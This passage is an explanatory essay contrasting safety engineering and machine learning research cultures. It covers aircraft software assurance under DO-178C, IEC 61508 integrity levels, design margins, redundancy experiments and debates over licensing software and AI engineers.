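# Safety engineering culture and machine learning research culture

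## The two professions and what they disagree about

Safety engineering is the discipline of designing and checking systems whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers call these safety-critical systems, and they include aircraft controls, nuclear reactors, railway signals and radiation therapy machines. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules that somebody wrote. Its researchers work mostly by experiment. They train a model, score it on a benchmark (a shared set of test tasks used to compare models), publish the result and try something else.

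The two professions disagree about frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and about the laboratories that build them. Critics trained in safety engineering accuse the laboratories of ignoring methods that are standard in other dangerous industries. Many machine learning researchers reply that those methods suit a different kind of machine, and that people learn what goes wrong with a model by releasing and correcting it. Most of the terms in the argument come from safety engineering, so they need explaining first.

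### The engineers' terms, on one aircraft

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records.

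Attention turned to the elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which translate commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. A month later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reported Airbus's conclusion that a recent software release had left the ELAC vulnerable to this kind of corruption. The US investigators described the software design only as a possible contributing factor, and their inquiry was still open when Daniels wrote.

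*Safety aspects* (2014), an international ISO/IEC guide for the committees that write technical standards, gives the basic definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as corrupted data in a computer that moves an aircraft's elevator. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so an engineer has to ask how often radiation will corrupt the data in a way that moves the aircraft, and how bad the movement will be.

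Severity is harder to judge than the October flight suggests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic, which means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Judged only by its outcome, the JetBlue flight was somewhere around "major", a grade that allows for distress among passengers and possibly injuries. But under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers on showing that a design complies with the regulations, an engineer must also account for the phase of flight and adverse conditions. The same five seconds just above a runway could destroy the aircraft, so the engineer has to grade that case too.

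No aircraft has zero risk. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, points out that the context matters a great deal. The same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in airline service than in military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than people accept in flight today. In 2022, commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

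Engineers check a design against its risks through verification and validation. Verification is checking that the system meets its written requirements, while validation is checking that those requirements are the right ones. For example, if the ELAC's computer is required to detect and ignore corrupted data, engineers verify this by corrupting data on purpose and checking the computer's response. If nobody wrote that requirement, the software could pass every test and still pitch the aircraft down, and only validation could expose the gap. The traditional engineering process starts with requirements analysis and runs through specification and design to testing and maintenance, because an error found late costs far more to fix.

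Assurance means using evidence and argument to give other people justified confidence that a system is safe enough. The FAA uses the narrower term "development assurance" for the planned steps a manufacturer takes to show that it has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Many industries make the argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety*, a textbook chapter for people who build products that use machine learning, explains that the writer of a safety case breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each is manageable enough to support with evidence.

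For the ELAC, the main claim might be that radiation cannot cause a dangerous pitch movement in airline service. It would rest on the claims that the computer detects corrupted data, that a second computer takes over when the first fails, and that the switchover does not itself move the nose. Tests under radiation could support the claim about detection. The October flight would count against the claim about the switchover, since the French notice tentatively places the pitch-down at a switchover between ELACs.

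If Airbus's analysis is right, a flaw entered service despite all this checking. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) described how the European regulator issued an emergency order on 28 November, just 29 days after the incident, and operators of some 6,000 aircraft spent the weekend changing software. The order required working ELACs before any further flight, although nobody had died. Aviation evidently also corrects products after release, as machine learning does, but an outside authority can ground an aircraft until the correction is made.

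### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict each next word in internet-scale text, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of error. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further on examples of good answers, or rewards it for outputs that people or other programs rate highly. The developer then runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Finally, the developer releases the model, often in steps, and strengthens safeguards as problems appear in use. The laboratories call this iterative deployment.

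No one in this sequence writes down what the model must output for a given input. The network is trained with text and an error score, and has no equivalent of the requirements document that the ELAC's programmers use. The National Academies committee wrote that machine learning components "are specified by their training data". The textbook chapter goes further and questions whether anyone can say what a correct output would be for many tasks. It is hard to say, for example, what the correct reply to a request for advice about a divorce would be. Some developers do publish documents describing the conduct they want from a model, and train it towards them. But a general description of good conduct leaves most individual outputs open, so a tester cannot check the model against it line by line, as the ELAC's tester can with the requirements document, and has very little else to use for verification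 in the engineers' sense.

### What the National Academies found

The committee studied machine learning inside physical systems such as cars, robots and medical devices. It said its most important finding was that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures", which they must reconcile for machine learning to deliver either performance or safety. It also judged that the two communities have "minimal interaction", but it gave no count of joint papers or shared conferences to support this, so the claim is best read as the opinion of well-placed people.

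*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar at which Thomas Dietterich, one of the pioneers of machine learning, said that his field had generally cared about average accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case. Suppose a detector must find a pedestrian in each of 1,000 test images, 30 of them taken at night. A detector that misses 30 pedestrians at random scores 97 percent, and so does one that finds everybody by day and nobody at night. A benchmark that reports only the average rates them equally, but an engineer would not allow the second to be used on roads after dark. Even the random misses are far too many for safety engineers, whose targets for critical functions are about one error in a billion.

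George Pappas, the committee's chair, drew the other contrast. Safety engineers restrict the domain in which a system operates until they can reach the performance they need, while machine learning researchers want a model that "generalizes across all environments". The engineers' approach might produce a self-driving car that may operate only by day on dry motorways. Large general-purpose models take the researchers' approach to its extreme, and the committee observed that the range of conditions for such a model exists only implicitly, in whatever the training and test data happen to cover.

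I think this disagreement is more than a matter of taste. A safety case argues that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting, but when a model is sold for every use in every setting, the person writing the case has no specific use or setting to start from.

The finding carries some weight because the committee included members of both professions. Dietterich, Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft Research came from machine learning and AI. Pappas works on control theory and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. Jonathan How and Anouck Girard are aerospace engineers, and Robert Griffin directs product safety at IBM. The people who briefed the committee included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a frontier laboratory, and Missy Cummings and Phil Koopman, academics who specialise in the safety of automated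 systems.

The balance was imperfect. Werner Damm, who holds a chair in safety-critical embedded systems at Oldenburg and has worked with the avionics and car industries on safety processes, resigned in July 2024. That left ten members, most of them professors, and nobody from an aircraft manufacturer or a reactor operator. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the study, and one of its staff was among the briefers.

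The committee attributed the divide to both sides. It wrote that machine learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical domains "without carefully examining all the risks", and that developers had already deployed systems in public without ensuring the properties that keep people safe. It also found that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain applications of it. It proposed a new engineering discipline in which researchers learn to think about whole systems and safety engineers accept what is distinctive about learned components.

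### Three claims in one charge

People who say that the AI laboratories neglect safety engineering are usually making three claims at once: that the laboratories ignore established assurance practice, that this practice would work for frontier models, and that its absence makes the models dangerous.

Safety engineers claim that machine learning laboratories lack their safety practices, that those practices would work there, and that the systems could do enough harm to need them. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. A researcher may readily admit that her laboratory has no safety case in the engineers' sense, but think that writing one would be an empty ritual. Someone else may think the practice is absent and would be useful, but doubt that a program for drafting emails can do harm on the scale of an aircraft. A reply can also answer one claim and leave another untouched.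 Showing that aviation standards do not fit neural networks answers the claim that the practice would work, but it does not show that the models are safe, and it would not be reassuring if no known method could provide assurance.

Whether the laboratories ignore the practice is a question about conduct, which can be judged against the written standards and the licensing rules for engineers. The evidence includes reviews of what the laboratories publish about their own checking, studies of how the research community decides which results to trust, and accounts from people who have worked inside the laboratories. Each of these sources has an obvious weakness. For example, a published policy records only what a laboratory has promised to do, and an insider has usually seen only part of the organization. The National Academies report helps only indirectly with this question, because its subject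 was machine learning in physical systems and it describes how two communities differ without auditing any company.

Whether the practice would work is a technical question with a different kind of evidence: statistical theory about what testing can prove, trials that apply engineering methods to AI systems, and argument among experts. The committee was partly pessimistic. The leading methods for mathematically verifying neural networks are still demonstrated on small image collections, and the committee concluded that it is not feasible to scale existing methods up "to provide meaningful safety guarantees" for large general-purpose models.

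But safety engineering involves more than verification. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, begins by assuming that components will fail. The textbook chapter advises builders to treat any learned model as an unreliable component and put safeguards around it, such as an independent monitor, a limit on what the model may do, and a way to undo its actions. This approach doesn't require a specification of the model, but it does require a system with a defined boundary, because safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. A laboratory that sells access to a general model leaves much of the system for its customers to build, so the approach might work well for a hospital's diagnostic tool and poorly for the model underneath it. Researchers have begun to try safety cases on frontier models themselves, which is a harder test.

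Danger is the hardest of the three to establish, because it is a claim about cause. Accident reports and incident records are the most direct evidence. But an accident at a laboratory without engineering controls does not show that the controls would have prevented it, just as the A320's nose-drop does not show that aviation's controls are worthless. There must be reason to think that a specific missing check would have caught the specific fault. A clean record is also weak evidence when the feared event is rare and very large. The danger also depends partly on what the models can do and who has access to them, which no study of a laboratory's habits can determine.

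## Independent checking and design margins in safety-critical standards

Engineers have written much of their established safety practice into standards, and most of these standards share two rules. The first, called independence, is that someone other than the designer must check the design. The second is that the design must withstand more than anyone expects it to meet, by a deliberate amount called the design margin. The rules apply more strictly where a failure could do more harm.

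### Levels A to E in aircraft software

Software for airliners normally follows DO-178C, a standard that a joint American and European committee completed in 2011. Following it is one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA. A manufacturer that uses DO-178C should meet every objective that applies to its software, such as showing that the software requirements comply with the system requirements. The manufacturer largely decides how to show that it has met each objective. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, that the activities in the standard are only suggestions, although the certification authority must approve any alternative.

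The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which engineers set before DO-178C comes into play. They first work out how a failure could affect the aircraft and the people in it, as LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* explains, and the severity of the worst case fixes the level. Software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, in the FAA's sense of multiple deaths, is level A. Software that cannot affect safety is level E and has no objectives at all. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for aircraft software, gives these counts:

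| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives to meet with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Some other published counts for the last column are three lower at each level from A to D, probably because they leave out three objectives about dealing with the certification authority. Those objectives are the same at all four levels.

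Going from level D to level C more than doubles the number of objectives, because the manufacturer must show its detailed design and source code as well as showing that the finished program meets the main requirements. Going from C to A adds only nine objectives, but the manufacturer must meet 25 more objectives with independence. So most of what DO-178C adds for the most dangerous software is independent checking of work that level C already requires.

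Holloway and Graydon list thirteen objectives that require independence at level B but not at level C. Ten cover the steps from the system's requirements down to the code that runs on the aircraft. At most of these steps, a checker compares one document with the one above it. The other three concern how thoroughly the tests exercised the code.

The level also determines how thorough the tests must be. Suppose a program may raise the spoilers on the wings only when the wheels are on the ground and either of two levers is set. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. Two tests are enough for that here, one with the wheels on the ground and the first lever set, and one with the wheels off the ground. Neither test sets the second lever, so if a programmer connected that lever to the wrong variable,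 the tests would miss the mistake. Level A requires tests in which each of the three conditions changes the outcome on its own. That takes at least four tests, one of which must set the second lever.

Verification "with independence" means that someone other than the person who wrote an item must verify it, according to *DAL A*, an encyclopedia entry on the previous edition of the standard. The verifier can still sit at the next desk and report to the same manager. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* explains that quality assurance staff, who check that the engineers follow their own plans, must have the authority to make the engineers act on reported problems, which puts them in a stronger position.

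The certification authority provides the outside check. It typically reviews a project four times, at planning, development, verification and final certification, and a project generally has to pass each review before moving on to the next. In the planning review, the authority examines how the manufacturer intends to verify the software, and the handbook calls the main planning document essentially a "compliance contract". A manufacturer that later wants to change its verification methods has to renegotiate with the authority, so it can't easily switch to weaker ones after seeing the test results.

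### Integrity levels and the independence scale

Outside aviation, the main general standard for programmable safety equipment is IEC 61508, first published in 1998. Railways, chemical plants and carmakers use standards derived from it. Lundteigen (2026), in the university course text *Functional Safety*, explains that the standard covers safety functions, such as closing a valve when reactor pressure rises too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee suggested that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and electronic flight controls SIL 4, although aviation has its own levels.

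For a function that has to act less than once a year, the level sets how often it may fail when needed. It also sets how far the assessor must stand from the people who did the work, on a scale reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*:

| SIL | Permitted chance of failing when needed | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Another person |
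| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Another person or another department |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Another department or another organisation |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Another organisation |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function that may fail once in 200 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. If the pressure rises dangerously once a year and the valve fails to close one time in 200, the reactor will suffer the dangerous event about once in 200 years. If that is too often, the engineers need a higher SIL or some other protection. Some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they doubt that anyone can build and run equipment that reliable, so they redesign the plant instead. Railway signalling does rely on SIL 4 functions, because a railway has few other systems to reduce the risk.

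The probability mostly describes hardware that wears out or breaks, for which engineers can collect failure data. It is little guide to design mistakes, so the level also sets how much effort goes into avoiding them. At SIL 3, for example, the standard highly recommends automated checks of the error-prone parts of a programming language, and a team that skips a highly recommended measure has to explain why. The standard makes no recommendation about those checks at SIL 1.

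The independence scale applies to the functional safety assessment, a judgement of whether the equipment will reduce the risk by the required amount. The assessment is mandatory, according to *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from the British industry group The 61508 Association. Assessors check whether the equipment meets its requirements, as a tester would, but also whether those requirements are complete and sufficient. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

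*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), US government guidance for mining equipment, defines the terms of the scale. An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from every department with direct responsibility for them. Where the scale offers a choice, as at SIL 2 and SIL 3, the more independent assessor suits designs that are complex or use new technology.

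An assessor from "another organisation" can sometimes come from within the same company. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, a help page that draws on the standard's own notes, explains that a large company may use an internal body if its management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small company might need an outsider even to meet the requirement for an independent person. The assessment can also be brief. Lundteigen describes one or two people preparing for a few days, visiting for a day or two, and spot-checking the main documents. An assessor with so little time will probably notice a missing hazard analysis, but could easily miss a subtle error inside one.

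Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions. A learned component has no written specification and no code that anyone can review in the ordinary way, and it may behave unexpectedly in situations its training did not cover. Engineers raised similar objections in the 1980s to programmable controllers, which were then replacing simple electrical relays. They said that software was harder to understand and that its faults could stay hidden for years. Industry eventually wrote IEC 61508 so that it could use programmable equipment safely. ISO and IEC published a first report on AI in safety functions in 2024 and are now turning it into a standard, so the exclusion of AI may not last either.

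### Margins, and what software has instead

Aircraft structures provide a clear example of a design margin. US regulations for transport aircraft start from the limit load, the greatest load that engineers expect the structure to meet in service. Multiplying this by a required safety factor of 1.5, a figure that dates from the 1930s, gives the ultimate load. The structure must withstand the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking.

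In steady level flight, the wings of a 70-tonne airliner carry about 70 tonnes. Regulations for large airliners require designers to allow for manoeuvres that raise the load to 2.5 times the weight, so the limit load is 175 tonnes. The ultimate load is 1.5 times that, or 262.5 tonnes. If all goes well, the aircraft will never use the last 87.5 tonnes of strength.

That extra strength protects against a weak batch of metal, a gust stronger than any on record, a careless repair or an error in the engineer's own calculation. Margins are attractive because the engineer doesn't have to know which of these will happen, or even to have thought of them all. They work because a wing that holds 175 tonnes will also hold any smaller load.

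Software has no comparable design margin. A program can give the right answer for an input of 175 and crash at 174, because a single wrong character in the code may affect only one value. Engineers cannot make a program's logic safer by multiplying a load by 1.5, and passing tests does not measure how close the program is to failing, so they need other forms of protection.

The usual safeguard is redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do the job. Suppose a computer has a one in a thousand chance of failing during some period, and a second, identical computer can take over. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Redundancy works well against broken hardware, but identical computers run the same software, so a mistake in it will make both fail at the same time.

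The remedy for shared mistakes is diversity, which means building the redundant components differently so that their mistakes should be independent. The Airbus A320 can move its elevators through either of its two ELACs, the computers behind the nose-drop in October 2025, or through computers of another type with different processors and software.

Engineers can also put a guard around a component they do not fully trust. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a nuclear reactor, where a protection system keeps pressure, temperature and flow within set limits without detailed knowledge of what is happening in the core. Guards help most when checking an answer is much simpler than producing it, because engineers can then verify the small guard far more thoroughly than the large component. They can also build a margin into the limits, so that the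 guard acts well before the reactor is in danger. Because the guard becomes part of the system, its failure is a new hazard that engineers must analyse.

### One requirement from hazard to review

The example below shows how the norms work together. Its details are invented, but its steps follow DO-178C and Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the traditional process. That account has eight steps, from a description of the system's surroundings to a final assurance case, and its examples of hazards include an uncommanded pitch down.

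Engineers begin with the hazard that the elevator computer could push the nose down without a command. Near the ground this would be catastrophic, so the software is level A. Under the safety requirements, it must also be impossible for a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, and the probability of such a failure must be below about one in a billion per flight hour.

The engineers give the flight control computer two channels that calculate the elevator command separately. Flight simulations show that the aircraft can tolerate a wrong command for 100 milliseconds. The engineers halve this and require the computer to cut off its output and hand over to another computer whenever the channels disagree for 50 milliseconds. This leaves a safety margin of 50 milliseconds, which they have to build into the requirement because nobody can add it to the program later.

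Before anyone writes code, the engineers validate the requirement by checking whether it removes the hazard. They notice that a cut-off creates its own hazard, because a brief electrical disturbance could disconnect a healthy computer and a second disturbance could disconnect its replacement. They add requirements to deal with this and repeat the process until no new hazards appear.

The software team now breaks the requirement into smaller ones. The program runs every 10 milliseconds, so a programmer specifies that it will cut off the output after five disagreements in a row. Somebody else must check this against the original requirement. Suppose the team has meanwhile chosen a faster processor, on which the program runs every 5 milliseconds. Five disagreements now take only 25 milliseconds, so brief disturbances will disconnect the computer too easily. The programmer, who has had "five"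 in mind for months, may well miss the problem, and a colleague who starts from the required 50 milliseconds is more likely to notice it.

Counting only disagreements that occur "in a row" creates a worse problem. A single moment of agreement resets the count, so data that is corrupt four times out of five would never trigger the cut-off. This behaviour came from the programmer's specification, not the original requirement. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement, and the software team must send it back to the people responsible for the system's safety. They know how an aircraft responds when four out of five elevator commands are wrong, and the programmer may not.

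Independent checkers compare the source code with the detailed requirements, and the finished program with both the high-level and detailed requirements. Testers show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Quality assurance staff confirm that these steps followed the plan, and the certification authority examines the records at each review.

Nearly every check in this sequence compares one item with another written earlier. If the engineers had never listed the hazard, or had graded it as minor, the software team could have done everything right and still produced a dangerous program. Holloway and Graydon likewise argue that, under DO-178C, correct software is safe only if a separate process has already put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of that process failing,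 because its designers had not dealt with the effects of a single faulty sensor.

### How well the norms hold up

In 1986 the American computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a direct experimental test of diversity, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, working separately. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran every version on a million more inputs.

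Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer about 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with the roughly 125 expected if failures had been independent. On a couple of inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were hard, and students who had not copied from each other went wrong in the same places, sometimes through different mistakes.

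The programs were small and the programmers were students, so the exact numbers may not carry over to aircraft, but the lesson does not depend on them. Suppose each of two programs fails once in a thousand inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million. If they actually fail together thirty times as often, the pair is still about thirty times better than either program alone. But an engineer who has promised one in a million is wrong by a factor of thirty, and has no easy way of finding out. Bloomfield and Rushby take much the same view almost forty years later. They have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable, but say it is very difficult to show by how much in any particular case.

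Knight and Leveson's result is also a concern for independent checking, because a reviewer with the same training as the author, reading the same specification, may misunderstand it in the same way. This is an inference, since they tested separate programmers and not reviewers, but the mechanism looks the same. The risk of a shared misunderstanding is a reason to prefer review by an independent organisation, as in IEC 61508, to review by an independent colleague, as in DO-178C, if the organisation's engineers think differently from the author.

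The levels themselves have weaker support. John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, raised this complaint in a 2001 paper titled *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* Ideally, data would show that level A software fails less often than level B, and level B less often than level C. But there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, as Rapita's handbook acknowledges. The one-in-a-billion figure is a target for the failure of the aircraft's function, and no calculation connects it to the 71 objectives.

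Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the full argument of DO-178C, explaining at each step why the evidence is enough for the conclusion. In many places neither the standard nor its supporting document gave a reason, so they had to write that meeting the objectives is sufficient because it is sufficient. The committee that wrote the standard had also tried to produce a full rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why, and least about why a given objective belonged at a given level.

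Holloway and Graydon found the standard's main arguments generally adequate on paper, but thought that a proper judgement would need the details of a real project. People can be right about what works even if they disagree about why.

The best evidence for the norms is the safety record of aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure of verification. They attribute all the failures to earlier steps, chiefly to wrong or incomplete requirements. They add that the methods behind this record are quite elementary, but slow and expensive. These are mainly code reviews, automated code checks and testing.

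This is an impressive claim from two people who know the field well, though they don't list the accidents behind it. They also wrote it before the A320's nose-drop, which may turn out to involve a missing requirement or a failure to check one. The larger difficulty is that airliners also have redundancy, trained pilots, regular maintenance and a regulator who can ground them, so it is hard to tell how much independent checking contributes to their safety. Nobody has flown, or will fly, a fleet without independent reviews to measure how many more aircraft would crash.

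Aviation's safety record is therefore good evidence that its safety system works as a whole, but much weaker evidence for any single part of it. The record does not prove that independent reviewers would help AI laboratories that have no hazard analysis, no fixed requirements and no authority that can stop a release.

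## Engineering licences and personal responsibility

The standards DO-178C and IEC 61508 govern how a company does and checks its work. An engineering licence belongs to an individual, who can lose it for approving a dangerous design, whatever the employer wanted. Nobody who builds a frontier model risks a comparable penalty, and neither do most engineers who design aircraft, so the two professions differ less on this point than people tend to assume.

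### What an American licence requires

Each US state licenses engineers under its own law. Wyoming passed the first such law in 1907, during a period of well-publicised and fatal construction failures. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011) describes the usual route to becoming a professional engineer (PE). A candidate earns an accredited engineering degree and passes a general examination in mathematics, science and engineering. The candidate then works for four years on increasingly complex projects, typically under a licensed engineer, and passes a second examination in one discipline. About two thirds of candidates pass the second examination at the first attempt.

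The licence gives an engineer the right to offer services to the public and to put a personal seal on plans. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that only the person who authorises a design needs a licence, even if hundreds of people worked on it. In return for the licence, the engineer accepts a legally binding code of conduct, which requires engineers to put public health, safety and welfare first, to work only within their competence, and to report misconduct by other engineers. Any citizen can complain to the state's licensing board, which can suspend or revoke the licence.

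In 1981, two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the roof on the same long rods. A late change hung the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) recounts that an engineer approved an unsafe change verbally, assuming a colleague would catch any mistakes. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers.

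In a large team, everyone can believe that somebody else has checked the dangerous part. A licensed engineer's seal counters this, because one person knows in advance that they will be blamed if the design fails.

### The industrial exemption

Unlike doctors, many American engineers can practise without a licence. The University of Nevada, Reno's *State licensing requirements for Professional Engineers* describes the licence as an "optional credential". Musselman and colleagues estimated that 1.7 million Americans had engineering degrees but only 475,000 engineers had licences. Some of those graduates had surely left engineering, but the law also explains part of the gap. Most states have an industrial exemption, which lets a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence. Legislators added many of these exemptions in or before the 1950s, at the urging of manufacturers and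 utilities.

Aviation relies heavily on the exemption. Florida exempts engineers who work for defence, space or aerospace companies, according to Bracken, a licensed engineer there. South Carolina passed an exemption for companies that hold an FAA production certificate, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill*. The Massachusetts register, *Total Licensed MA Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors as of date given* (2024), shows one licensed aeronautical engineer in January 2012 and none a year later, when the state had over 6,000 licensed civil engineers. A few aircraft designers may have held mechanical or electrical licences instead. The national examiners have stopped offering an aeronautical examination.

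Pilots and aircraft mechanics need individual licences, but for design and manufacture the regulator mainly approves the aircraft and the company rather than individual engineers. The independent checkers that DO-178C requires don't need a licence.

Britain relies on individual licences even less. Anyone there may work as an engineer and call themselves one. Professional institutions award the protected title "Chartered Engineer" after reviewing a candidate's education and experience, and can withdraw it for misconduct. But an engineer who loses the title can usually carry on working. The law reserves only a few tasks for approved individuals, such as supervising the construction of large reservoirs.

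American engineers disagree about whether the exemption is safe. NSPE (2014) wants states to phase it out and says anyone in charge of engineering that could endanger the public should have a licence. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, replied that obtaining licences in several states burdens engineers and companies without making the public safer. Aviation's record partly supports ASME, since designers who were mostly unlicensed produced very safe aircraft, though a regulator had to approve their designs.

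### Texas and the software licence

In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. No software examination existed, so the state used a rule that let engineers with at least 12 years' experience skip the examinations if they provided more references and underwent closer scrutiny. By May 2002 it had 44 licensed software engineers, according to an article in Communications of the ACM by Donald Bagert, who had sat on the Texas board's advisory committee. Bagert argued that programmers should help write the rules. He thought that the board at first saw software as a branch of electrical engineering, and that the committee had corrected this.

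The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, refused to help license software engineers. In May 1999 its council called licensing premature and said that it would not solve the problems of software quality. A year later the ACM left a joint committee on the software profession because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. According to the association's account in Communications of the ACM, the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council thought the field was "too immature to give such assurances".

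John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had run the 1986 experiment on independently written programs, chaired an ACM task force on licensing software engineers as professional engineers (PEs). Its members included an expert in certifying aircraft software and an executive from a maker of implantable medical devices. They unanimously concluded that licensing would not protect the public. Almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would be exempt. There was no agreed body of knowledge to test, and a test of minimal competence would do little for the quality of the most demanding software. In most states, a PE licence also doesn't specify a discipline, so a civil engineer could legally approve software and would have to judge their own competence to do so.

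Supporters continued to argue for licensing. In *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, Laplante (2011), who chaired the committee developing a software examination, imagined a hot-pizza vending machine that explodes and burns two people because of a software error. A young entrepreneur with no formal education had written the program in a basement and sold it to a vending company. Laplante asked who would be liable and whether anyone could have reduced the risk. In a state with the industrial exemption, however, the vending company's own programmers wouldn't have needed a licence either.

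The software engineering licensing examination began in 2013. NCEES, the national council that runs the engineering examinations, counted 81 candidates in its first five sittings and decided to end it after April 2019. In April 2017, only 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). IEEE-USA pointed out that candidates first had to pass the general engineering examination, for which many competent programmers had no preparation. They also had little to gain, because most could do the same job without a licence. The voluntary licence attracted hardly anyone, but we can't tell from the low numbers whether a compulsory one would have made software safer.

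### Whether the ACM's reasons apply to machine learning

The ACM objected that the general examination tested fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. A new profession could write its own examination, but the lack of a body of knowledge would be a more serious obstacle.

Machine learning has some settled knowledge that a licensing examination could test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built hundreds of AI tools to help hospitals. Sharma cites a review of 62 models for detecting the disease or predicting its course, which found none fit for clinical use. Reviewers of such tools found "basic errors" in how developers had trained or tested them. An examination could require candidates to recognise, for example, that a test is worthless if it reuses patients from the training data.

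Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies liability for software, expects agreement to grow. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), he observes that commercial developers use similar methods and that the most capable models share a narrow set of designs. But knowing how to build a model is different from knowing how to show that it is safe. Choi cites US government guidance that describes a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks. Knight and Leveson's task force found a similar gap in software, where a committee documenting the field's essential knowledge had left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require.

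Licensing examinations can also fall behind the field they test. The task force noted that examiners typically took three years to update an examination, and thought this too slow for computing. Machine learning changes even faster. An examination written in late 2023 would predate the first models that work through a problem at length before answering, which were released in 2024.

The ACM's worry about false assurance applies more strongly to frontier models than it did to software. An engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge can rely on building codes, calculated loads and a known safety margin. Someone who sealed a frontier model would have evaluation results but no accepted way to turn them into a probability of harm. Sharma replies that medicine is uncertain too, since doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. But regulators require trials of those drugs first,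 so patients aren't relying on the doctor's licence alone. Many people would probably take a seal on a frontier model to mean that the model was safe, when it could reliably show only who had decided to release it.

### Sharma's licence and Choi's malpractice

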